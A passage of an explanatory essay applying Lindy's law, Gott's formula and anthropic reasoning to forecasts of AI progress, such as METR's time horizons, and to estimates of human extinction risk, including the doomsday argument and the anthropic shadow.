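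Alexander recommended Lindy's law as the default for someone who does not understand what drives a trend. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the law gives it an 86% chance (60/70) of erupting within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about 1 in 900 million. Alexander dated the current era of AI progress, in which developers improve models mainly by making them larger, from 2019. That made the era seven years old, so the law gave it a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two years.

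His second essay that month, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, was about people who think that large language models can never become AGI and that AGI will take a new paradigm. The transformer, the design behind these models, was nine years old, so the law gives a 25% chance (3/12) of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dated to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He concluded that even people who expect a new paradigm should not assume that AGI is far away.

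The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. It estimates the timing of only the next advance, which may not be enough for AGI. If AGI requires two, the formula cannot estimate when the second will come, because the time since the last advance resets to zero when the first arrives, and the formula gives no sensible answer at zero.

Alexander considered whether later advances might be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy ones. He replied that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. But constant gaps are inconsistent with Lindy's law, under which the expected wait grows with each year that passes without an advance. Deep learning and the transformer were seven years apart by his dates, so if the gaps were constant,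 the next advance would have been due in 2024 and would become more overdue with each further year.

### The curve that flattened too soon

Alexander gave first place in his list of mistaken sigmoids to a paper about METR's measurements. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. For each model it then fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log task time))

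where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task time equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon since 2019 at 196 days.

The following month, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, fell on June 6, 2025. This kind of curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was at most about four and a half hours.

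The next models soon passed the ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the ceiling. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its set of tasks. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December, before the Wharton paper appeared, but the paper does not list that model.

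*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Ge and colleagues' second model treats a system's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers later train into it. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July. The November figures count against this model too, though it had only a few months in which to be wrong. Ge and colleagues presented both curves as plausible alternatives rather than firm forecasts, and said a new breakthrough could keep the exponential going.

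*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, compares four models that fit METR's measurements about equally well but diverge sharply afterwards. METR avoids fitting sigmoids for a similar reason. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when growth has not yet slowed, small changes in the data can move the sigmoid's fitted ceiling enormously. When several curves fit the past, the forecast depends largely on which one the forecaster thought likely beforehand, and Lindy's law is one way to choose among them.

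The forecast also depends on which trend Lindy's law is applied to. METR's seven-year trend comes mostly from tasks with answers a computer can check, so it doesn't show that progress has lasted as long on everything else AGI would have to do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with OpenAI's figures for its own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

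### Start dates and clocks

Alexander admitted that 2019 was a somewhat arbitrary start date. The table recalculates his 22% with other dates, counting whole years up to 2026.

| Start date | What began | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | AI research | 70 | 3% | 2096 |
| 2012 | Deep learning's success in image recognition | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
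| 2017 | The transformer | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | Alexander's scaling era | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

Alexander's own statement of the law favors the last row, because it sets the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape equal to the time since its last change. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, another online analysis, estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

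Part of that acceleration may come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the acceleration was real, the faster trend was only two years old in 2026, and Lindy's law gives even odds that it will change again by 2028.

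But the last change was a speed-up, and the next could be one too. Someone who thinks the next change is equally likely to be a speed-up or a slowdown would put the chance of a slowdown within two years at 25%, close to Alexander's figure. Another speed-up may already have happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, in which METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If the current trend began in October 2025, it is one year old, and Lindy's law gives a 67% chance of another change within two years.

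The unit used to measure a trend's age can matter more than the start date. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training run doubles every six months, roughly its recent pace. The seven years since 2019 contain 14 doublings and the next two years would contain four, so the chance of the trend ending in those two years is 4/18, or 22%, the same as when counting years. The two methods agree when growth is steady, but growth since 1956 has not been steady. Davidson's 59 doublings up to 2020, plus 12 since, give a chance of 4/75, or 5%, whereas counting years gives 3%.

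If developers can afford only one doubling a year from now on, the figure based on the trend since 2019 falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. The trend seems safer only because it is now measured as improvement per doubling, and there would be half as many doublings. AI would therefore improve more slowly even if the trend held.

Applying Lindy's law to compute itself, rather than to the number of doublings, gives a very different answer. Four doublings take two years and multiply the compute of the largest training run by 16, so the chance that the trend lasts through them is 1/16, and the chance that it ends within two years is 94%. Spreading probability evenly over doublings gave the same answer for the side, area and volume of a cube because each is a power of the others. Compute grows exponentially with time rather than as a power of it, so here the answer depends on which of the two we measure.

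### Testing the law on Broadway

Gott tested his formula on the 44 Broadway plays that were running when his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the formula's 95% intervals. Of 313 world leaders in power in 1993, 94% left office within their intervals.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the top of each interval is about 1,500 times the bottom. Ord also shows that a Lindy estimate is as likely to be too high as too low for anything sampled at a random moment, even a human life. If someone guesses, in every year of a person's life, that the person will live as many more years as they already have, half of the guesses will be too high. But the guesses will be terrible, giving a five-year-old five more years and an 80-year-old 80 more.

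*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) tested Gott's prior on Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. If the prior were right, each doubling of running time would contain the same number of shows. Instead, the number peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell sharply. For a show that has been open for four days, Gott's formula gives a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data the chance was 78%. Few of the plays in Gott's sample were that new, so he had few chances to make this mistake.

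Olum thought that Gott had also left out a step. A show's chance of playing on any given date is proportional to its total run, T, which cancels the factor of 1/T from the random moment of observation. We then learn from a show's age only that T is at least that long, and the rest of the forecast comes from the prior. With Gott's prior, the result is proportional to 1/T, which has an infinite area under its curve and so gives no forecast.

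Gott's predictions did well because the two errors partly cancelled. Beyond the peak, the density of real running times fell roughly as 1/T^1.7, which is close to the 1/T² he had derived by faulty reasoning. The law works fairly well for established Broadway shows because of how long such shows happen to run. Nobody has a comparable dataset of technological trends like the one in AI, and Alexander's examples cannot substitute for one, since he chose them because the forecasters had been wrong.

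### When the law holds

Lindy's law is sometimes explained by things getting sturdier as they age, which would be an odd assumption about AI progress. Ord shows that it is unnecessary. Suppose that a trend has the same chance k of ending in each short interval, so its chance of surviving t years is e^(−kt). If k is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to K, the average chance of survival is

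(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), which halves whenever t doubles, as in Lindy's law. The trend's underlying risk of ending is no lower in its seventh year than in its first, but an observer has learned by then that k is probably low.

A weaker form of the law holds even if the risk rises with age. If the risk rises in proportion to t^b, the chance of lasting r more years after a long run is about (t/(t + r))^a, with a = b + 1. Other assumptions give the same formula with different values of a. For example, the essayist Nassim Taleb assumes that robustness drifts up and down at random until it hits zero, which gives a = 0.5. The table uses four values of a for a trend that has lasted seven years.

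| Assumption | a | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness drifts at random | 0.5 | 21 years | 12% |
| Same pattern as established Broadway shows | 0.7 | 12 years | 16% |
| Constant but unknown risk, or Gott's prior | 1 | 7 years | 22% |
| Risk rises in proportion to age | 2 | 3 years | 40% |

The Lindy effect disappears if the risk grows exponentially, which Ord suggests is why human lifespans do not follow Lindy's law. AI progress might not follow it either. If each unit of compute carries the same unknown risk of running into an obstacle, and compute doubles every six months, then the yearly risk also grows exponentially. The 94% figure came from this calculation. On this view, the trend's median remaining life is always six months, however long it has lasted, and its survival since 2019 would be astonishing.

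The law also requires that k can be arbitrarily close to zero, so that the trend could last almost indefinitely. But spending on AI cannot outgrow the world economy forever, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. If someone is sure that such limits will end the trend by 2036, when it would be 17 years old, cutting off the prior there raises the chance that it ends within two years from 22% to 38%.

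Alexander agreed that a known limit should replace the default. His example was the airspeed record, which stopped at about 3,500 km/h. A good engineer could have worked out the limit of the engines, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for anything faster. But people can be wrong about how close a limit is. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

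### Booming trends and missing causes

Gott's argument depends on the moment of observation being random, and nobody chose a random moment to ask about AI. Spectacular trends prompt people to ask how long they will last, and a trend may be most spectacular near its end. Suppose people only ask during the last third of a trend's life. Then a seven-year-old trend has at most three and a half years left, and a 67% chance of ending within two years. If people only ask during the first third, the trend has at least 14 years left and no chance of ending within two.

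It is hard to know which is closer to the truth. ChatGPT made AI progress a popular topic in late 2022, when Alexander's trend was almost four years old. The trend has continued for about four years since, so anyone who thought the attention meant it was near its end was mistaken, but this is only one case.

A more basic objection is that a trend's age doesn't explain why it should continue. Alexander largely accepted this. He preferred models of data center growth and algorithmic progress, and asked anyone who expects an early end to either offer such a model or explain why they reject Lindy's law. Ord adds that Gott's version depends on complete ignorance, and generally fails once someone learns what kind of thing they are dealing with or how long similar things have lasted. AI forecasters know about chip supply, electricity, investment and how much AI now contributes to its own development.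 Some of this suggests an earlier end, and some suggests further acceleration.

Without a causal account, it is also unclear what seven more years of the same trend would mean. If the time horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 114 years of full-time human work. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach roughly 143,000 years. METR's software tasks could not measure time horizons anywhere near that long, and the argument over AGI would presumably be settled long before then.

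## Humanity's survival record as a prior for catastrophe

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, much longer than any trend in AI. Some people take this record as a reason to start with a low probability that AI, or anything else, will kill everyone in the coming century. If the risk in a typical century were high, our ancestors would almost certainly not have survived 2,000 centuries.

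### How high the annual risk could have been

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant annual extinction risk μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and calculated how likely humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be at different values of μ. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance is below one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, or about 0.11% per century, it is about 10%. They concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 per year.

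These limits come from the chance of surviving at a given risk, so we still need a prior to get the probability that the risk is that high. If the prior is spread evenly over values of μ, the probability that μ exceeds 1 in 87,000, given our survival so far, is also 10%, and the average estimate is 1 in 200,000. If the prior is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, the probability is 0.6% and the average is about 1 in 1.1 million. The limit of 1 in 14,000 holds under almost any prior. To end up at even odds between that risk and a negligible one, someone would have to start out thinking the higher risk a million times more likely.

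Lindy's law, applied to the same 200,000 years, gives a chance of extinction within the next century of 100/200,100, or about 1 in 2,000. (Ord, counting centuries as trials under Laplace's rule, gets 1 in 2,002.)

Other species have similar records. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000. The median lifespan of hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 970,000 years, corrected for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

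Supervolcanoes came closest to exceeding the bound. By one estimate, an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material occurs every 17,000 years, but these may not be nearly deadly enough to cause extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

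### What the bound leaves out

The calculation covers hazards that have stayed constant or become less dangerous over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state explicitly that it sets no limit on the risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases or AGI, because our ancestors never faced them. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, for example, is no evidence about how dangerous those weapons are.

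The bound can still help assess natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Someone who thinks that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that air travel, crowded cities and other modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold if they accept the limit based on the genus *Homo*. A critic can then ask what would have caused so large an increase.

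Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to rely on much rougher estimates for human-made risks. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds gives a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural hazards combined. This comparison depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption.

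Ord's estimates for the next century are much higher for human-made risks than for natural ones. He puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. The online discussion *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* examines what he included in his figure of about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. That figure is about 90 times the 0.11% limit on natural extinction. One can consistently accept both, and the AI figure also covers outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future.

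### The case for starting low anyway

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's total of 1 in 6 is far too high. He had said on another podcast that if he had to give a number, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower. In a later interview, Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, the hosts asked him why 1 in 6 should be less plausible than, say, 1 in 600. He answered that humans, like most species, are "very hard to kill", and that many species last for millions of years. He could name only one mammal species that a pandemic had driven to extinction, a rat confined to a single island. Humans are more numerous and more spread out, and they can make vaccines.

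*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, similarly argues that to drive humanity extinct, a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone, in every environment where people live, and defeat their attempts to learn about the threat and respond to it. It also warns that new technology may produce weapons more devastating than nuclear bombs. People's ability to learn and respond is a great advantage against a volcano, but it may be a smaller one against an AI system that can also learn and respond.

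Thorstad also argues from the failure of earlier warnings. Researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and in his view found extinction from any of them very unlikely. He thinks this should also lower our estimates for AI and future biotechnology, where there is less evidence. Pierson and Gibert suggested that if there is a substantial risk, it must come from the hazards that are hardest to rule out. Thorstad agreed, but saw no reason to think there is a substantial risk.

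Failed warnings alone give little support for a probability as low as 1 in 600. Under Laplace's rule, five false alarms lower the probability that the sixth is real only from 1/2 to 1/7. Someone could reasonably expect most warnings of extinction to be false before hearing any of them, but that expectation is itself a low prior. Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean implausible, and when asked why a claim is implausible, he acknowledged that "we're mostly back to priors".

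The estimate depends on how confident someone is that the old record still applies. Suppose a person gives 90% to the view that extinction risk is still about 1 in 2,000 per century and 10% to the view that new technology has raised it to 1 in 6. Their overall estimate is 1.7%, and almost all of it comes from the second view. For an estimate as low as 1 in 600, they would have to be more than 99% sure of the first view. The long record can't justify that confidence, because both views fit it equally well. The sceptic needs other evidence that new technology is unlikely to cause extinction, such as the record of past technologies.

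### Counting only the years since 1945

One response is to count only the years in which humans have been able to destroy themselves. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, which gives 81 years of survival by 2026. The table repeats the calculation for these 81 years and for the four years since the release of ChatGPT.

| Record | Years | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving so far | Chance of extinction within the next century, by Lindy's law |
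|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Since the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 36 | 55% |
| Since ChatGPT | 4 | 44% | 96% |

An annual risk of 1 in 36 amounts to a 94% risk per century, so the record since 1945 rules out very little. It is also weak evidence for choosing between Ord and Thorstad. The chance of surviving 81 years is 86% if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, and 99.9% if it is 1 in 600. The Bayes factor in favor of the lower figure is therefore only 1.16, which would raise a 50% credence in that figure to 54%.

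The 55% and 96% in the last column come from applying a rule that assumes almost nothing about the risk beforehand to very short records, so they are not reasons for alarm. Suppose that in 1945 someone used Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. By 2026 they would put the chance of extinction within the next century at 0.98%, compared with 0.99% without any record.

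Even four years may overstate the relevant survival record for AI. If the danger comes from systems that can overpower humanity, and nobody has built one, that record is zero years long. The first such system might also pose a one-time risk rather than one that recurs every year, in which case an annual rate would be the wrong model.

### The survivorship objection

All of these calculations treat survival as evidence of safety. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) objected that nobody can look back and find that their own species went extinct. They called the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow, and argued that it makes past records understate the risk.

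Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets would have someone to study the geology. Only 50 of those 550, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high. If every eruption were fatal, all the survivors would find no past eruptions, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record should give us no confidence about the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

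Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could affect their bound. They assumed early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. If that step could happen at any time, the limits on annual risk rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. In a world where humans typically die out within 1,000 years, the few populations that develop science must do so quickly, so they find a short record. A 200,000-year record would still be strong evidence against such a world.

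The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, partly because signs of modern human behavior appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. The records of other mammals and of mass extinctions also fit the same bound, and they depend little on whether humans survived to study them.

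Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, because survival is itself evidence and those who raise the objection take it for granted before looking at the rest of the record. We can check this with the numbers from the volcano example. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They want to compare an eruption chance of 1/2 per period with 1/11, the frequency they observed.

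- The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% if the eruption chance is 1/2 and 39% if it is 1/11. Survival favors the lower chance by a factor of 281.
- Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39% if the eruption chance is 1/2 and 9.9% if it is 1/11. This favors the higher chance by a factor of 3.9.

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives a Bayes factor of 72 in favor of 1/11. We would get the same factor if a coin of unknown bias landed heads once in 11 tosses and no result endangered anyone. Ćirković and colleagues were right about the second step, but the first outweighs it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also concluded that the naive estimate is probably fine.

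Thomas applies the same reasoning to the human record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction takes it as given that humans became observers, although humans had to survive long enough to do so. If we also count that fact as evidence, the likelihood is again e^(−μt) times a constant, and the original limits stand, even if observers need a fixed 200,000 years to appear.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She could have discovered that humans were extinct, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence that the risk from volcanoes is low. Jack, a human, knows the same facts about Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change either one's estimate of the risk.

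A narrower version of the objection survives, but it depends on a contested view about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose there are vast numbers of planets like ours, all with the same annual risk, and observers always need 200,000 years to appear. Some observers will then exist whether the risk is high or low, and all of them will find a long record. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if randomly selected from these observers, and so learns nothing about the risk from finding such a record. Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. Lower risks leave more planets with observers, in proportion to e^(−μt), so this assumption restores the original result. Thomas avoids choosing between the two assumptions by holding that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations,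 whatever they would have believed before knowing who they were. Whether the doomsday argument succeeds also depends on the dispute between these assumptions.

This dispute matters little for AI, because the long record does not cover new technology whoever is right. It could still matter for human-made risks in one way. Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that the anthropic shadow may hide a natural catastrophe that is long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could set off. His main example is runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, our survival is evidence against that kind of fragility too.

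## The doomsday argument and what it implies about AI

The number of years humans have lasted suggests that extinction in any given century is unlikely. The doomsday argument instead uses the number of humans born so far, about 100 billion, to suggest that extinction is more likely. If trillions of people are still to come, everyone alive today is among the very first humans, whereas if humanity dies out soon, our place in the order of births is fairly typical. Supporters of the argument take this as evidence that the total number of humans who ever live will be small.

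Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002) recounts that the physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie became its main defender.

### Two hypotheses about how many people will ever live

The reasoning is easiest to see with two identical-looking urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the ten-ball urn and 1 in a million from the other, so the Bayes factor is 100,000 in favor of the ten-ball urn, and they should be 99.999% sure they picked it.

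To apply this to humanity, we use the self-sampling assumption, which treats each of us as chosen at random from all humans who will ever live. If N people will ever live, the chance of having any given birth rank (place in the order of births) from 1 to N is 1/N.

Suppose N, the total number of humans who will ever be born, is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone with a birth rank near 100 billion had a 1 in 200 billion chance of that rank under the first hypothesis and a 1 in 200 trillion chance under the second, so the Bayes factor is 1,000 in favor of the smaller number. The factor is the same for a rank of 60 billion, the figure Bostrom used.

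| Prior for 200 billion | Prior odds | Odds given our birth rank | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5% (Bostrom's example) | 1 to 19 | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

At today's rate of about 140 million births a year, the total number of humans ever born would reach 200 billion in about 700 years and 200 trillion in about 1.4 million years. Humans could therefore reach the larger total without space colonies if they lasted about as long as many other species.

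The posterior also depends on which totals we compare. If the alternative to 200 billion is 200 quadrillion people spread across the galaxy, the Bayes factor rises to a million, and a 1% prior on the smaller total becomes 99.99%. Adding totals in between lowers the posterior for the smallest total a little. With equal priors on 200 billion, 2 trillion, 20 trillion and 200 trillion, it is 90%.

Leslie did not conclude that an early end is certain. Someone who starts out confident enough in a long future can accept the argument and still be fairly confident. Leslie hoped that people who accepted it would work harder to prevent extinction.

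### The prior inside Gott's version

Gott never states a prior in his version of the argument. He applied the formula behind Lindy's law to births, which gives a 95% chance that fewer than 2 trillion humans will ever live. He also put the chance that we will colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion. The table compares his formula's results on two clocks, assuming a constant 140 million births a year.

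| Clock | Past so far | Median time left | 95% interval for time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 100 billion | 700 years | 18 to 28,000 years |
| Years | 200,000 | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |

According to Bostrom, the doomsday argument has to be based on births rather than years because population growth makes a randomly chosen human more likely to live in a late, crowded century than in an early one. Using births shortens the median estimate of humanity's remaining time by a factor of almost 300.

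The formula contains the prior behind Lindy's law, which spreads probability evenly over doublings. If N is the total number of births, this prior is proportional to 1/N, and *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2018) shows that it gives someone with birth rank r a posterior of r/N². According to *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994), Gott later explained that he had adopted an "appropriate vague Bayesian prior".

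Bostrom objects that we are not ignorant enough to use it. Stonehenge has stood for about 4,000 years, but a terrorist who has explosives and plans to blow it up tonight should not expect it to stand for another 4,000. Similarly, we know a good deal about what might end humanity or help it survive.

Other vague priors also give very different answers. With a prior proportional to 1/N^s, the chance that the total will exceed 20 times the births so far is 1/20^s. This chance is 5% for Gott's s = 1, 22% for s = 0.5 and 74% for s = 0.1. Benétreau-Dupin argues that someone who has no idea what N is should hold a family of priors that fall at different rates, and that doing so removes Gott's prediction.

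### Simpson's 0.2% a year

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, converted the argument into an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year, or 13% by 2100. A simple calculation nearly reproduces the annual figure. With a posterior of r/N², the risk in the coming year is roughly that year's births divided by all births so far, or 140 million / 100 billion = 0.14%. Simpson allowed the true birth rank to differ from 100 billion by up to a factor of three, which raises the risk to about 0.17%.

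His figure is about 170 times the limit of 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered probable for natural hazards. It also assumes that births stay constant. If annual births halved, the annual risk would halve too. Simpson's one optimistic reading is that if technology extends lives almost indefinitely, people could have very few children, and humanity could last for ages without many more births.

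Simpson derived the r/N² posterior by imagining many civilizations across the universe. He assumed that their total populations follow a Pareto distribution, with many small civilizations and a few enormous ones, and spread his prior for the minimum size evenly over orders of magnitude. The result depends on how he relates the size of civilizations to their number, but not on how steeply the distribution falls.

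### Whether our existence is evidence too

The best-known reply uses the self-indication assumption, which Olum credits to the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks. Before considering our birth rank, we multiply the prior for each hypothesis by the number of people in it. Equal priors on 200 billion and 200 trillion people become odds of 1 to 1,000. Our birth rank then shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 in favor of the smaller population, making them even again. A 1% prior likewise stays at 1%.

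Olum compares two experiments. In the first, an experimenter tosses a coin, draws ten people from a large pool if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. Anyone who learns they were chosen should be 99% sure of tails. If they then learn they are in one of the first ten rooms, heads and tails are equally likely again.

In the second experiment, the experimenter promises to include you whichever way the coin lands. Being chosen is now no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes heads 99% likely. The doomsday argument treats each of us like this guaranteed participant. Olum objects that the experimenter cannot have made the same promise to all thousand people, since only ten take part if the coin lands heads.

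Kopf and colleagues reach the same result by asking what the prior describes. Someone who studies asteroids or nuclear weapons estimates the probability of various human histories. The probability of finding oneself in each history is a different quantity, and would give more weight to histories with more people.

Their analogy uses a short road with, say, 200 houses and a long one with 200,000. If we pick a house at random from both roads, it is almost certainly on the long one. But if we learn that it is the 100th house from the north end of its road, it is equally likely to be on either road, because each has exactly one such house. The doomsday argument corrects for a bias toward the long road, and someone who gave the roads equal probability from the start has no bias to correct.

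An estimate of AI risk based on evidence about AI systems is an estimate of how likely various histories are, so Kopf and colleagues would leave it unchanged. They claimed only to have shown that people who start from such estimates don't need the doomsday argument, not to have refuted it. Leslie had already rejected this kind of reply because he thought it treated us as immaterial souls who had once hoped for bodies, and whose chances of getting one rose with the number of bodies there would be.

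The self-indication assumption also has a serious drawback. Suppose that physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the assumption could tell the physicists that they don't need to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is almost certainly true. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject the assumption.

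Simpson claims that his forecast holds with or without self-indication. His calculation treats the total number of observers in the universe as independent of the size of each civilization, so smaller civilizations must be more numerous. If two universes have equal total populations, but one has civilizations of 200 billion people and the other has civilizations of 200 trillion, the first has 1,000 times as many civilizations and therefore 1,000 times as many people with our birth rank.

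But if both universes have the same number of civilizations, they have the same number of people with our birth rank, and self-indication cancels the shift as before. This second comparison seems more natural, since it is hard to see why intelligent life would arise on 1,000 times as many planets just because civilizations die young.

### Who counts as an observer

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its answer depends on the reference class. The answer could change tenfold if we included earlier human species or other great apes. If our descendants implant computers in their brains before colonizing the galaxy, and we decide they are no longer human, the argument may not count against colonization at all. Neal thinks a judgment about who counts as human should not affect a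 prediction about whether anyone will settle other planets.

Leslie answered that people can choose the reference class to suit their question. For example, they can include descendants with godlike intelligence if they want to know about them, and otherwise leave them out. Bostrom replied that this can give incompatible answers to a single question. Suppose a person is sure that humans who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. If they run the argument once with this group and once with all humans, they will get two different probabilities of extinction by 2100.

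Neal proposes that we use everything we remember as evidence, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". Exactly one person has your birth rank whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people ever live, and the chance that this person has your other memories is the same in both cases. This removes the doomsday argument's shift toward a smaller total population without using a reference class. The results usually match those of combining self-sampling with self-indication, so Neal also has to answer the story of the overconfident philosopher. He argues that favoring more observers is reasonable when two theories differ in how densely observers occur, and that the story is inconclusive when they differ in the size of the universe.

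Simpson challenges sceptics to explain why our position in space should be representative of humanity but not our position in time. Lampton (2020) answers in *Doomsday* that we can observe a complete distribution in space, whereas in time we have records only of the past. But reasoning from one's position can also mislead in space. Neal imagines a resident of the world's highest village, a Himalayan settlement of 100 people, who does not know whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. Reasoning from their rank by altitude, they would favor a few million by a factor of 1,000, and they would be wrong. Simpson defends the method by arguing that if it works for 98% of people, it must fail for the other 2%, including this villager.

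Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend the doomsday shift in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, using a method close to Neal's. Their evidence is that someone with all the memories of a woman called Alice exists, and that Alice is the person selected from the reference class. Only the person with Alice's birth rank could have her memories, so the first fact is equally likely for every N large enough to include that rank. The second has probability 1/N, which brings back the factor of 1,000 in favor of 200 billion.

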